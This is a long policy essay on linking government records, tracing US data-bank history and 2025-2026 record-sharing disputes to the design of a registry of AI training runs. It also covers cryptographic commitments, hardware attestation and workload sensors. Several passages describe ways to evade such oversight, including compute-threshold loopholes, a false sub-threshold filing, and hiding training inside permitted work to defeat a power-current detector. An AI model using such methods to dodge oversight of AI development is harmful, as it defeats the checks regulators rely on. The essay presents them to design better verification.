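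Separate databases form a de facto data bank when they are linked so well that an official can query them as if they were one. The records must share an identifier, such as a Social Security number or an address, and somebody must have permission to compare them, but the files can stay in separate places.

The main benefit of refusing a central database was that it would delay a later government that wanted to misuse the records, and that delay shrinks as separate records become easier to match. Refusal can also leave the links between records unregulated, because legislators who have rejected a database see no need to write rules for one.

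### Congress stopped the network but not the matches

Agencies reported 858 data banks to Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee, which together held about six records for every American. Those data banks could be paired in 367,653 ways. A law against a central database would not have stopped agencies from comparing the records in any of these pairs, though most of the comparisons would have been pointless.

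Congress could still stop a link that needed expensive new equipment. In February 1974 the General Services Administration (GSA), which bought computers for other agencies, invited bids for a project that became known as FEDNET. The project would have equipped one of GSA's own computer centers and four at the Department of Agriculture, and eventually connected them to several thousand terminals. The two agencies planned to buy together because they hoped for a quantity discount, according to GAO's *Improved Planning* (1975), a report by Congress's auditors. But some members of Congress saw the project as a second attempt at the National Data Center, and feared that the network would grow to link every modern computer in the government.

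The planners had again neglected privacy. Agriculture held records of farmers' incomes and finances, but it had not worked out which of its data were sensitive, so it could not write realistic security requirements. In a May speech, *National Computer Conference*, Vice President Ford (1974) pointed out that the government designs a nuclear reactor's safeguards before building it. He wanted a "privacy impact statement" before anyone approved a network of this size. Ford had already persuaded President Nixon to withdraw an order that let Agriculture read farmers' tax returns for statistical purposes. In July the agencies dropped the network from the purchase.

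Four years later the head of the auditing office reviewed the episode in *Challenges of Protecting Personal Information in an Expanding Federal Computer Network Environment* (Staats, 1978). He wrote that the tax, social security and veterans' agencies already held large stores of personal data. Apart from the cost and the difficulty of identifying some people, he said, only the lack of central access kept officials from compiling dossiers. Staats thought engineers could protect a shared network reasonably well against outsiders, but he worried more about people with authorised access. He also noted that agencies might still link their computers one day.

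By then, some agencies had found a simpler way to link records, which needed only copies of computer tapes and no network. In 1977, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began Project Match, which compared welfare rolls with federal payrolls and covered 18 states and several other places. The Civil Service Commission's general counsel objected that the payroll data had not been collected to catch welfare fraud. The commission released its tape anyway, reasoning that the department could have obtained the data under freedom-of-information law. The Defense Department declared the transfer a new "routine use" under the Privacy Act.

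By March 1978 the project had flagged 7,100 federal employees who might be ineligible for welfare, more than officials could properly follow up. The number of federal matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984, and Congress set no general procedure for them until 1988. The projects Congress stopped had needed a building or a large contract, while the practice Star had described kept growing.

Matching records could also lead to serious errors. In 1982 Massachusetts compared its welfare recipients with bank records and sent about 160 people notices ending their benefits. More than 110 of the notices were based on mistakes, such as using a wrong Social Security number or counting money held in trust for a funeral.

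### The consolidation of 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on eliminating "information silos". It required agency heads to give designated officials prompt access to all unclassified records, and to share and consolidate those records across agencies as far as the law allowed. They had 30 days to remove internal rules that prevented this. The order was meant to find waste, fraud and duplication, which is a reasonable aim. Agencies estimated that they had made $162 billion in improper payments in the previous fiscal year, and one agency may well pay someone who is listed as dead in another's records.

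Much of the early access went to the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a team the President set up to cut spending. The Privacy Act lets an agency's own employees read records they need for their duties, so the government placed DOGE staff inside agencies as employees, where they could read the records without moving them elsewhere. In spring 2025 a federal judge in Maryland, Ellen Hollander, barred the team at the Social Security Administration from most personal records because the agency had not shown why the team needed them. The Supreme Court lifted her order on 6 June without deciding whether the access was lawful.

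The following January the Justice Department corrected what it had told Hollander's court. Members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One had signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to compare voter rolls with government data, although the agency had found no evidence that the group received any records. Once staff have access to an agency's systems, a rule limiting them to the data they need is hard to enforce.

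Other courts disagreed about DOGE's access to agency records. In June 2025 a judge in New York found that the government's personnel agency had probably broken the Privacy Act by opening its files to DOGE. In August an appeals court in Virginia threw out an injunction that had protected records at three agencies, including the personnel agency.

History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* reports that officials also sought tax and healthcare records for immigration enforcement, which was unrelated to why the records were collected. The tax records had an older and more specific protection, a 1976 law that lists who may see a tax return and on what conditions. It lets criminal investigators ask for certain details about people they name. Under an agreement of April 2025, immigration officers asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about almost 1.3 million people, and in August the IRS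 sent them about 47,000 addresses. In November, after the addresses had gone out, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, suspended the arrangement because the IRS had probably violated the 1976 law. She could check the officers' requests against each condition in the law, which is easier than deciding whether a new use is "compatible" with an old one.

### The citizenship-checking system

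The government's largest documented link uses a program called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, or SAVE. Congress created it in 1986 so agencies could check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. For nearly four decades, it searched mainly immigration records, generally for one person at a time, and usually could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States.

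On 25 March 2025 the President ordered the Department of Homeland Security to help states check the citizenship of voters, and told the Social Security Administration to make its records available. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how the enlarged system works:

1. A state or local official uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers, for one person or a whole voter roll.
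2. Homeland Security sends the list to the Social Security Administration.
3. The Social Security Administration compares the list with its own files and reports whether the details match, and whether each person is a citizen, was born abroad or has died.
4. Homeland Security returns the results to the official, who may have to ask for proof of citizenship from anyone the system could not confirm.

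The system links the two agencies' separate databases without merging them into a central store, but it is helping to create new databases. If a state supplies only part of a Social Security number, Homeland Security receives the full number and keeps it in its own records. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the administration also uses the system in a project to compile lists of adult citizens in every state.

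Officials launched the enlarged system two months after the order. In 1967, checking every voter against the social security files would have taken a government years. Opponents of the data center had fought to keep the two agencies' records separate, but that separation delayed the enlarged system by only a few weeks.

The government argues that states have a right to ask whether a registered voter is a citizen and that federal officials have a duty to answer. Solicitor General D. John Sauer told the Supreme Court that the system had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,270, as potential noncitizens. Supporters may be right that these registrations are worth checking even if opponents are also right that noncitizens on the rolls are very rare.

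Critics object on practical grounds that some of the people flagged are citizens. Social security files may still list a naturalised citizen as a foreigner, and one plaintiff, a registered voter in Louisiana, showed that hers did. Even a tiny error rate matters when officials search so many people for something so rare. If the system wrongly flagged two voters in every ten thousand, it would flag 13,000 citizens, almost half of all the people flagged. The state is supposed to contact these people before removing them, but a voter who misses the letter could lose their registration.

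Critics also object to how the government built the federal voter verification system. Joffe-Block (2026), in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*, notes that officials expanded it without following the Privacy Act's rules on public notice. The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several individuals sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for them and blocked the expanded system, finding that it violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the general law on how agencies make decisions. Swenson and Hussein (2026), in *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*, quote her as writing that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens".

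The appeals court voted two to one against suspending the judge's ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments only after losing. EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database* welcomed the decision as a barrier to mass purges before the midterm elections. Three weeks later, on 25 September, the Supreme Court revived the system, with three justices dissenting.

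In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court majority relied on a 1996 immigration law. Under that law, no government entity or official may restrict the sending of information about citizenship or immigration status to the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have wanted officials to have to break either this law or the Privacy Act, so the 1996 law probably prevails. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that the 1996 law restrains people and agencies, but the restriction here comes from an act of Congress. The majority called this distinction illusory because an official who refuses to share information must invoke some law.

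The majority's reading fits the broad wording of the 1996 clause, but Jackson's better explains why Congress left detailed confidentiality laws in force. On the majority's reading, that single clause would have deprived those laws of effect. The decision is provisional and lets the government use the system while the appeal continues.

### What the Privacy Act stopped

The Privacy Act gave opponents of these projects grounds to sue, helped shut down the enlarged citizenship system for 95 days, and made officials explain in court what they were doing with the records. Because the law required a published notice, journalists could point out that one was missing.

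The Act did not stop the system from starting. Sooknanan refused an early injunction in November 2025 because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. By the time she ruled against the system, states had already run tens of millions of voter records through it. The Act also did little about staff whom an agency had brought inside, and a broadly worded clause in another statute could override it. An AI registry's founding law could fail in the same way if it did not specify which other laws it overrides.

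History News Network cites the historian Sarah Igo's argument that the Act may even have encouraged data collection, because it answered the problem with "transparency, in the form of still more data". Igo is right that a notice does not limit what an agency keeps. But keeping records in separate agencies had some value. The acting heads of the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service left in early 2025 amid disputes over access to records. Their departures did not prevent the access, but a single custodian who agreed with the policy would have had no reason to resign, and the public might have learned of the access later.

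### The scattered records of AI

Governments and private groups already hold, or may soon hold, many of the facts that a registry of training runs would contain.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State filings | California; New York from 2027 | Who the large developers are, their incidents and some risks from internal use | In force or about to be |
| EU notifications | European Commission | Which developer has a model above 10^25 operations | In force |
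| Export licences | Commerce Department | Who is buying controlled chips, how many and for which country | In force |
| Cloud customer checks | Cloud providers | Who rents the chips | US rule proposed in 2024 |
| Chip location checks | Chip makers or exporters | Roughly where a chip is | US bill introduced in 2025 |
| Power and building permits | Counties, states and utilities | Site, power supply and building dates | In force, often public |
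| Maps from satellite images | Research groups | Size and progress of data centers | Published |

Identity checks on cloud customers would fill a gap in any record of who owns chips, because the owner of a data center often rents it to someone else. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. That reporting requirement came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked.

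Chip location checks are a response to smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to confirm their location. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer correctly, and to time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Texas is not in China, without revealing its exact location. But if officials kept every result with the buyer's name, they would have a rough compute registry.

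Outsiders can map the largest sites without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company announcements to estimate how much computing power a data center has. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building roughly indicates how much electricity the chips inside can use.

This kind of linkage can serve the public. In 2025 environmental lawyers in Memphis compared aerial photographs of an xAI data center with its permit applications. The photographs showed 35 gas turbines, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had applied for permits for 15. Ervin wanted citizens to be able to check on powerful institutions, and the lawyers could do so without a registry.

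### Four records and one training run

Suppose a French developer rents a data center in Ohio to train its next model. No law makes it register the run, but four other records exist:

- A county permit allows an obscure property company to draw 280 megawatts at a particular address.
- A public satellite map shows all the cooling equipment at that address in place by the end of February.
- A cloud provider's customer file lists the French developer as the only tenant there from 1 March to 29 May.
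- In March the developer notifies the European Commission that a new model will pass 10^25 operations.

The address connects the first three records, and the developer's name connects the customer file to the notification. An analyst can then estimate the size of the run. At 140 megawatts for every 100,000 chips of the H100 class, the site could power 200,000. If they run for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed of 10^15 operations a second:

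200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations a second

8 × 10^19 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

The analyst now has a likely developer, place, size and finishing date for a run about six times the usual American threshold. The permit contains no reference to AI, and the notification does not have to include the Ohio location.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The site may have newer chips, which do more work for the same power, or the developer may be using half the chips to serve customers. As in Massachusetts, the records could match perfectly and still lead to a false conclusion. But matching them is much easier than matching people's files was in 1967, because there are few frontier developers, and data centers don't change address or appear under different nicknames on different forms.

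Anybody could obtain the permit and the map. A rival would have trouble getting the customer file, though companies often announce large leases to investors. American officials could ask the cloud provider for the customer file and might learn about the notification through Brussels or the Commission's public list.

Unlike a developer that had written its own registry entry, this one might never learn that officials had made the estimate, so it could not correct a mistake before they acted on it. Neither the Privacy Act nor the Trade Secrets Act would reliably stop one department from using another's estimate. Each of the four records has its own rules, or none, and no statute sets a purpose or a deletion date for the result of joining them.

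### Refusing a registry and creating one

If Congress refuses to create a registry, these records will still accumulate for their separate purposes. Officials who want to know about training runs will have a strong incentive to link them, and could end up with most of a registry that no legislature had designed. Few of the people who voted for the 1996 immigration law can have expected it to support checks on whole voter rolls thirty years later. An old clause on export controls or industrial surveys might likewise help someone link records about AI.

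A registry would make separate records easier to link. It would give every developer, model or cluster a verified name and address, and probably a number. If other agencies put that number on export licences, permits and customer files, it would make those records easier to match, as the Social Security number did for records about people. Willis Ware's committee opposed a standard identity number in 1973 for this reason. The registry's law could forbid such links, but a later Congress could allow them, or a court could find that an earlier Congress had already allowed them.

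Refusing a registry protects small owners of chips more than large ones. A frontier developer's data center can use as much electricity as 200,000 homes, and it appears in permits and on public maps. Refusing a registry would hide little about it and would leave the linked records without rules. Sixteen H100 chips, by contrast, draw about 22 kilowatts and fit in a cupboard at a university. Officials currently have very few records to link to their owner, and a registry of small clusters would create one. For these owners, refusal still gives much of the protection it gave in 1968. Chip location checks could take that protection away, since they would apply to someone with one controlled chip as well as to someone with 100,000.

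## Designing an AI registry with these safeguards

A high threshold is the simplest way to protect small owners of chips, because a registry of training runs above 10^26 operations would not need to list them. The remaining dangers concern a few large developers and whoever holds their filings. Congress could reduce these dangers by choosing a suitable custodian, restricting how the registry is used and leaving some facts out of it. None of the bills before Congress makes all the choices that the history of the data center suggests.

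### An independent custodian

In 1968 the House subcommittee advised putting any data center under an independent commission. That advice suits an AI registry well, because almost every department that might run the registry also buys AI or controls its export, and a commission would do neither.

McKernon and colleagues would put the registry inside a government agency, with as little outsourcing as possible. They want the people who monitor AI to work closely with the people who write AI policy. They cite the credit-rating firms before the 2008 crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft as warnings against outsourcing. A commission with its own engineers would avoid outsourcing, but it would slow oversight because policymakers would have to ask it for reports instead of looking things up themselves.

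A commission could fail through neglect. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the July bill for this kind of neglect. A commission without enough money to hire engineers would have to borrow them from developers or the National Security Agency, and that would bring back the conflicts of interest.

The commission could also lose its independence. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions before their terms ended, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the members sued. Fixed terms are therefore weak protection. It is safer for the commission to hold little information, because new commissioners can't hand over documents that the commission never collected.

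### Permitted uses and a log of searches

The statute should list the registry's purposes and forbid every other use of its filings. Three purposes would be enough: to show who is responsible for each large training run, to decide which models officials should test, and to reach developers in an emergency. Anyone who used a filing for something else would face the same penalties as a census employee who misuses answers. The statute should also protect the copy of a filing that the developer keeps, as Congress did for copies of census forms in 1962, and name the information-sharing laws that it overrides. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, reports that the FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. That exemption would keep the reports from journalists and competitors, but not from other government departments.

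A closed list of purposes would block some useful disclosures. For example, a registrar who noticed signs of chip smuggling in a filing could not tell the export-control office. Loose drafting could also defeat the list, since a purpose such as "promoting AI security" would permit almost any use.

The system should record who opens each filing, when, and for which purpose. In a registry of ten developers, forty searches a week would produce about 2,000 log entries a year, few enough for one auditor to read in full. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a better auditor than an inspector general whom the President can dismiss. After 90 days, the commission could also tell developers who had read their filings. The log would be sensitive, because it would show whom officials were investigating. It would also miss cases where an official read a filing for a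 proper reason and then described it to a colleague.

### Expiry dates and new votes

Each filing needs a deletion date, and the registry needs an expiry date. If Congress authorised the registry for five years, supporters would have to show what officials had done with the filings before Congress renewed it. But a useful registry might lapse because Congress was busy. The chemical-security program's authority lapsed in 2023, and its files were still in place when a hacker broke in six months later. The law should therefore order the commission to delete everything within, say, 60 days of a lapse.

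As under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold themselves but would need a vote of Congress to lower it. Adding a purpose to the registry should also require a vote, so that officials can't expand it quietly. Both rules would make the registry slow to adapt. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations in 2027 would take about 10^25 two years later, and would not have to be registered.

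Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists four other loopholes that researchers have found in compute thresholds:

- improving an existing model with a small amount of further training;
- transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one;
- enlarging a model after its initial training;
- spending the extra compute when the model answers questions instead of when it learns.

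The FRONTIER Act's rule on later modifications would close part of this gap. To address the rest, Congress could commit to voting within 60 days on any lower threshold the commission proposed, though a later Congress could abandon that commitment.

### Which facts to collect

A good test for including a field is whether a different answer would change an official's decision. Training compute passes because it determines whether the registry covers the model, and an emergency telephone number passes too. The number of parameters adds little once officials know the compute, and a full list of training data adds little if testers can examine the model's dangerous abilities directly. If an omitted field later turns out to predict accidents, Congress could add it for future filings, but nobody would have the old figures.

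McKernon and colleagues would let the public look up whether a developer had registered a particular model, and would keep everything else confidential. This would stop competitors and criminals from browsing the entries. But they also favor confidentiality because a private registry would face less public scrutiny and so be easier to set up. The data center's planners also avoided scrutiny at first, and it didn't help them. The commission should at least publish its rules, the number of filings and inspections, and the auditor's findings. Laws that make developers publish their own safety reports can give the public more information about each model without adding to the government's files.

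Security plans, staff lists, training logs and full test reports could stay with the developer. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that international nuclear inspectors check some instrument records on site, under the owner's supervision. It also suggests ways to reduce what an owner must keep, such as storing records for only a few days, or keeping only a small sample that inspectors choose without seeing the contents. A thief who broke into the registry would not find the developer's documents, and another department could not obtain them from the commission. But inspections would take longer, and a dishonest developer would have time to rewrite documents before the inspectors arrived.

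For some purposes, such as judging whether the threshold is too high, officials need only an industry total. In 1967 the data center's planners offered to hold only summaries and samples, but a sample of one AI developer in ten would fully expose each developer in it. A total reveals less about each company, provided several contribute and none accounts for most of it. Statistical agencies withhold totals that fail such tests, and in an industry this small the commission would have to withhold many.

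### Fingerprints of training records

If records stay with the developer, inspectors need to know whether anyone has altered them. A cryptographic commitment makes this possible. It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a sound hash function nobody can find two files that share one. For a run lasting 87 days, it would work like this:

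1. Every hour the developer saves a record of the data, code and chips in use and the state of the model. The whole run produces 2,088 records.
2. The developer adds a long random number to each record and computes the fingerprint. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against the fingerprint.
3. The developer joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one is left.
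4. The developer files that last fingerprint, which fits on a single line.
5. Later, an inspector asks for hour 1,000. The developer produces the record, its random number and the 12 other fingerprints needed to recompute the last one. If the result matches the filing, nobody has changed the record since.

The inspector learns nothing about the other 2,087 hours. Filing a fingerprint every day, as well as at the end, would leave less time to invent records.

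Storage would be cheap compared with the training run. Hourly copies of a model with 10^12 parameters would take up about 4,200 terabytes. At $90 for 2 terabytes, a price that Baker and colleagues cite, storing them would cost about $190,000, or a few times more with the extra data needed to resume training. Renting 100,000 chips for the run at $2 an hour each would cost about $418 million. The greater drawback is the security risk, because every saved copy gives a thief another chance to steal the weights.

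A matching fingerprint shows that a record is unchanged, but the record may have been false from the start. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) separates these two questions in its system for checking fine-tuning, which lets the client choose which part of the computation to verify. *OVIG* (2026) describes a similar system, where auditors pick intervals at random after the trainer has posted its fingerprints. The trainer must keep the evidence available, and the system does not keep the data private during a dispute.

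Random checks work well against widespread lying. If 5% of the hourly records were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only one record were false, the chance would be under 3%.

Reading 60 records is easy, but re-running the hours of computation they cover would take 8.6 × 10^24 operations, or about 250 days on a government cluster of 1,000 chips. Inspectors would have to re-run much shorter stretches. They would also have to tolerate small differences between their results and the developer's, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can vary. A dishonest developer could try to hide a change within that tolerance.

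Developers can also use commitments to prove facts about a finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the auditor chooses a measure and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals the test questions only after the developer has committed, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. The developer then returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof, which certifies mathematically that the committed model earned the score and reveals nothing else about the weights.

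Liang and colleagues timed the main operations for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, producing a proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a proof for a model with one trillion parameters would take almost three hours for each 512-token passage. Proving that a developer carried out a whole training run as described is much harder. They cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition model.

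### Totals without individual figures

Secure computation lets companies calculate a total without revealing their own figures. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) describes a common method, secret sharing, in which each company splits its figure into pieces that reveal nothing on their own.

Suppose three developers used 3, 5 and 4 units of compute last quarter, where a unit is 10^26 operations. Each developer picks two random numbers below 100, then chooses a third so that the last two digits of the sum equal its figure. It sends one number to each of three offices:

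| | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 41 | 87 | 75 | 03 |
| Developer B | 62 | 18 | 25 | 05 |
| Developer C | 90 | 33 | 81 | 04 |
| Last two digits of each office's total | 93 | 38 | 81 | 12 |

Each office publishes only its total. Together the totals give 12, the sum of the developers' figures (3 + 5 + 4), but no office has learned any developer's figure. All three offices would have to collude to find one. The offices could be the commission, the Government Accountability Office and a university.

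This technology is in use, though not widely. The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used it to compare men's and women's pay across local employers. *CryptDough* (2026) presents a general engine for such calculations, shaped partly by the council's needs, and describes current applications as niche.

Secure computation doesn't stop a company from entering a false figure, though an inspector could check the figure later if the company had committed to it. It also can't hide what participants can infer from the result. Developers A and B could pool their figures and subtract them from the total of 12 to find C's.

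### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation would make inspectors less dependent on the developer's own records. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the approved program, the inspector knows, without seeing the data, that the machine loaded that program.

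Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much protected computing slows work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells it. On one machine with eight chips, training was 10% to 13% slower, which would add roughly 10 to 13 days to an 87-day run. But that run needs 100,000 chips, and they did not test several linked machines. They did not test security either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may not give auditors enough information about a run that uses many. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips could resist a determined owner, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies.

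Safety testing is a more realistic use for now. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which the auditor loads secret test questions and the developer loads a secret model into a sealed part of a computer. The computer releases only the score and a signed statement linking that score to the model's fingerprint. The prototype worked with an 8-billion-parameter model, but cost nearly 22 times as much as ordinary testing on AI chips. The UK AI Security Institute has also piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology nonprofit.

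Ansari rates company reporting, cloud billing records and physical inspection as ready to use. Proofs of training and meters built into chips still need research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster, but the device is only a schematic design. A registry opening in 2027 would have to rely mainly on filed fingerprints and human inspectors.

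### A run of 3 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 March 2027 with 100,000 chips and finishes on 26 May. If the developer had to report only after passing the threshold of 10^26, it would report on day 29. Two weeks' grace, as in the EU, could delay the notice until day 43, when the run was half finished. A notice within a week of the start would reach the commission 80 days before training ended. Because this notice would cover only a run already under way, officials would have less opportunity to press for quiet changes to a company's plans.

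In the month after training ends, inspectors choose 60 of the hourly records by their fingerprints, and the developer may delete the rest. This reduces the saved models from 2,088 to at most 120, one for the start and one for the end of each chosen hour. The periods below are illustrative, but each filing has a fixed end.

| Fact | Where it is | Who can read it | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the developer has registered the model | Public website | Anyone | Five years after the developer withdraws the model |
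| Legal and emergency contacts | Filed in confidence | Commission staff | When the developer replaces them or leaves the registry |
| Compute to the nearest 10^26, with start and end dates | Filed in confidence | Commission staff | Two years after training ends |
| Safety test scores | Filed in confidence | Commission staff and government testers | Two years after training ends |
| Fingerprints of training records | Public website | Anyone | Two years after training ends |
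| The 60 chosen training records | Developer's site | Inspectors | Two years after training ends |
| All other training records | Developer's site | Nobody outside the company | From one month after training ends |
| Security plan, staff list and full test reports | Developer's site | Inspectors, who may not copy them | The developer decides |
| Inspectors' notes of a fault | Filed in confidence | Commission staff | When the developer has fixed the fault |
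| Industry total for compute | Public website, if enough companies contribute | Anyone | Permanent; each company's shares go at once |
| Log of who opened a filing | Government Accountability Office | Auditors; each developer sees its own entries after 90 days | Five years |

The commission never receives the model's weights, the address of the data center or plans for future runs.

### A false filing

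Suppose the developer claims that the run used 0.8 × 10^26 operations, just below the threshold, and files nothing. Inspectors who learned the cluster's size from permits or public maps could ask how the developer had used the rest of its capacity. The developer might say that the chips were serving customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-center operators keep their own register of workloads so that they can answer such questions.

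A sensor could help check that answer. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to one chip's power supply and fitted software to the pattern of permitted work. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Across 100,000 chips, that rate would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for simultaneous alarms from thousands of chips.

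The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson found a way to defeat the method. If an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the software learns to classify training as permitted. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work made one kind of hidden training undetectable.

Until such sensors work on whole clusters, employees are probably the better check. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, since a large AI project involves hundreds of people. The statute should protect anyone who reports a missing filing. A developer could still hide the omission by letting only a few loyal staff know about it.

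### A hostile administration

A President who replaced the commissioners could read every filing, but would learn little about a developer beyond a rounded compute figure, some dates and its test scores. The power to inspect is more dangerous, because inspectors could arrive every week, demand the staff list and take up senior engineers' time. The law could allow two routine inspections a year and require a judge's warrant for more, though this would also slow an honest commission with good reason to worry.

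Filings should remain valid until a court finds otherwise, and the commission should have no power of its own to stop a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached", meaning its emergency powers. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Under that rule, the Commerce Secretary could not act on the commission's evidence without others' approval, though urgent orders would take longer.

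These safeguards would mainly deny the government a ready-made file and give the auditor a record of what officials had read. The administration could still use other laws, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, and Congress could rewrite the registry's statute if it supported the President.

### A hacker and an emergency request

A hacker who copied the registry would get contacts, dates, rounded compute figures, test scores and any notes about faults that developers had not yet fixed. Those notes are the most dangerous item, so they should contain only the fault's reference number, and the description should stay at the developer's site. An impostor could also use the contacts to phone a developer and claim to be from the commission, so developers should call the commission back on a number they already have.

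Altering the registry could do more harm than copying it. If the law let customers use only registered models, deleting one entry could make thousands of companies stop using a lawful product. A hacker who replaced a model's fingerprint could make an honest developer look like a liar. A signed receipt for every filing would let the developer prove what it had submitted, and public copies of the fingerprints would expose the change. But a thief could still try to steal the saved models and security plan from the developer's site.

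Suppose an official calls at two in the morning to say that a stolen model is attacking hospitals. The duty officer calls the official's agency back, two commissioners approve the request, and the official has the developer's emergency number within half an hour. The auditor learns of the request the next day, and access ends after a week unless a judge extends it. The commission can answer quickly with little risk, because a dishonest official who invented an emergency would gain little more than a phone number.

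The registry holds no addresses, so it could not show where the stolen model was running. Officials would have to ask cloud companies, and people might die because of the delay. If the evidence were unclear, Baker and colleagues would start with a request for clarification and then a focused investigation. They would demand that whole clusters be switched off only in extreme cases, because a mistake would be very expensive.

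### Whether the warning would come in time

People who fear a sudden disaster will find this registry too weak. On day 7 the commission learns that a large run has begun, but not what the model will be able to do. The developer could start using the model for its own research the day after training ended. If government testers needed another 60 days, their warning would come too late to prevent that use. A dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations would never appear in the registry.

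Requiring six months' notice of a training run, as in the Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024, would help testers prepare but bring back the danger of private pressure on developers. Someone who thinks a single run could be catastrophic may reasonably accept that danger. But they probably want runs to require a licence, because advance notice is of limited use to officials who can't refuse a run.

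More registry fields would do little to solve this problem, because testers have to try the model itself. They could start with versions saved during training. A separate law could give them access halfway through the run and again before any internal use. In the example, the halfway test would begin in mid-April, about six weeks before the model was finished. The day-7 notice would give the testers five weeks to prepare, which may be enough if the commission already has trained staff and computers. If it has neither, even six months' notice would probably not be enough.
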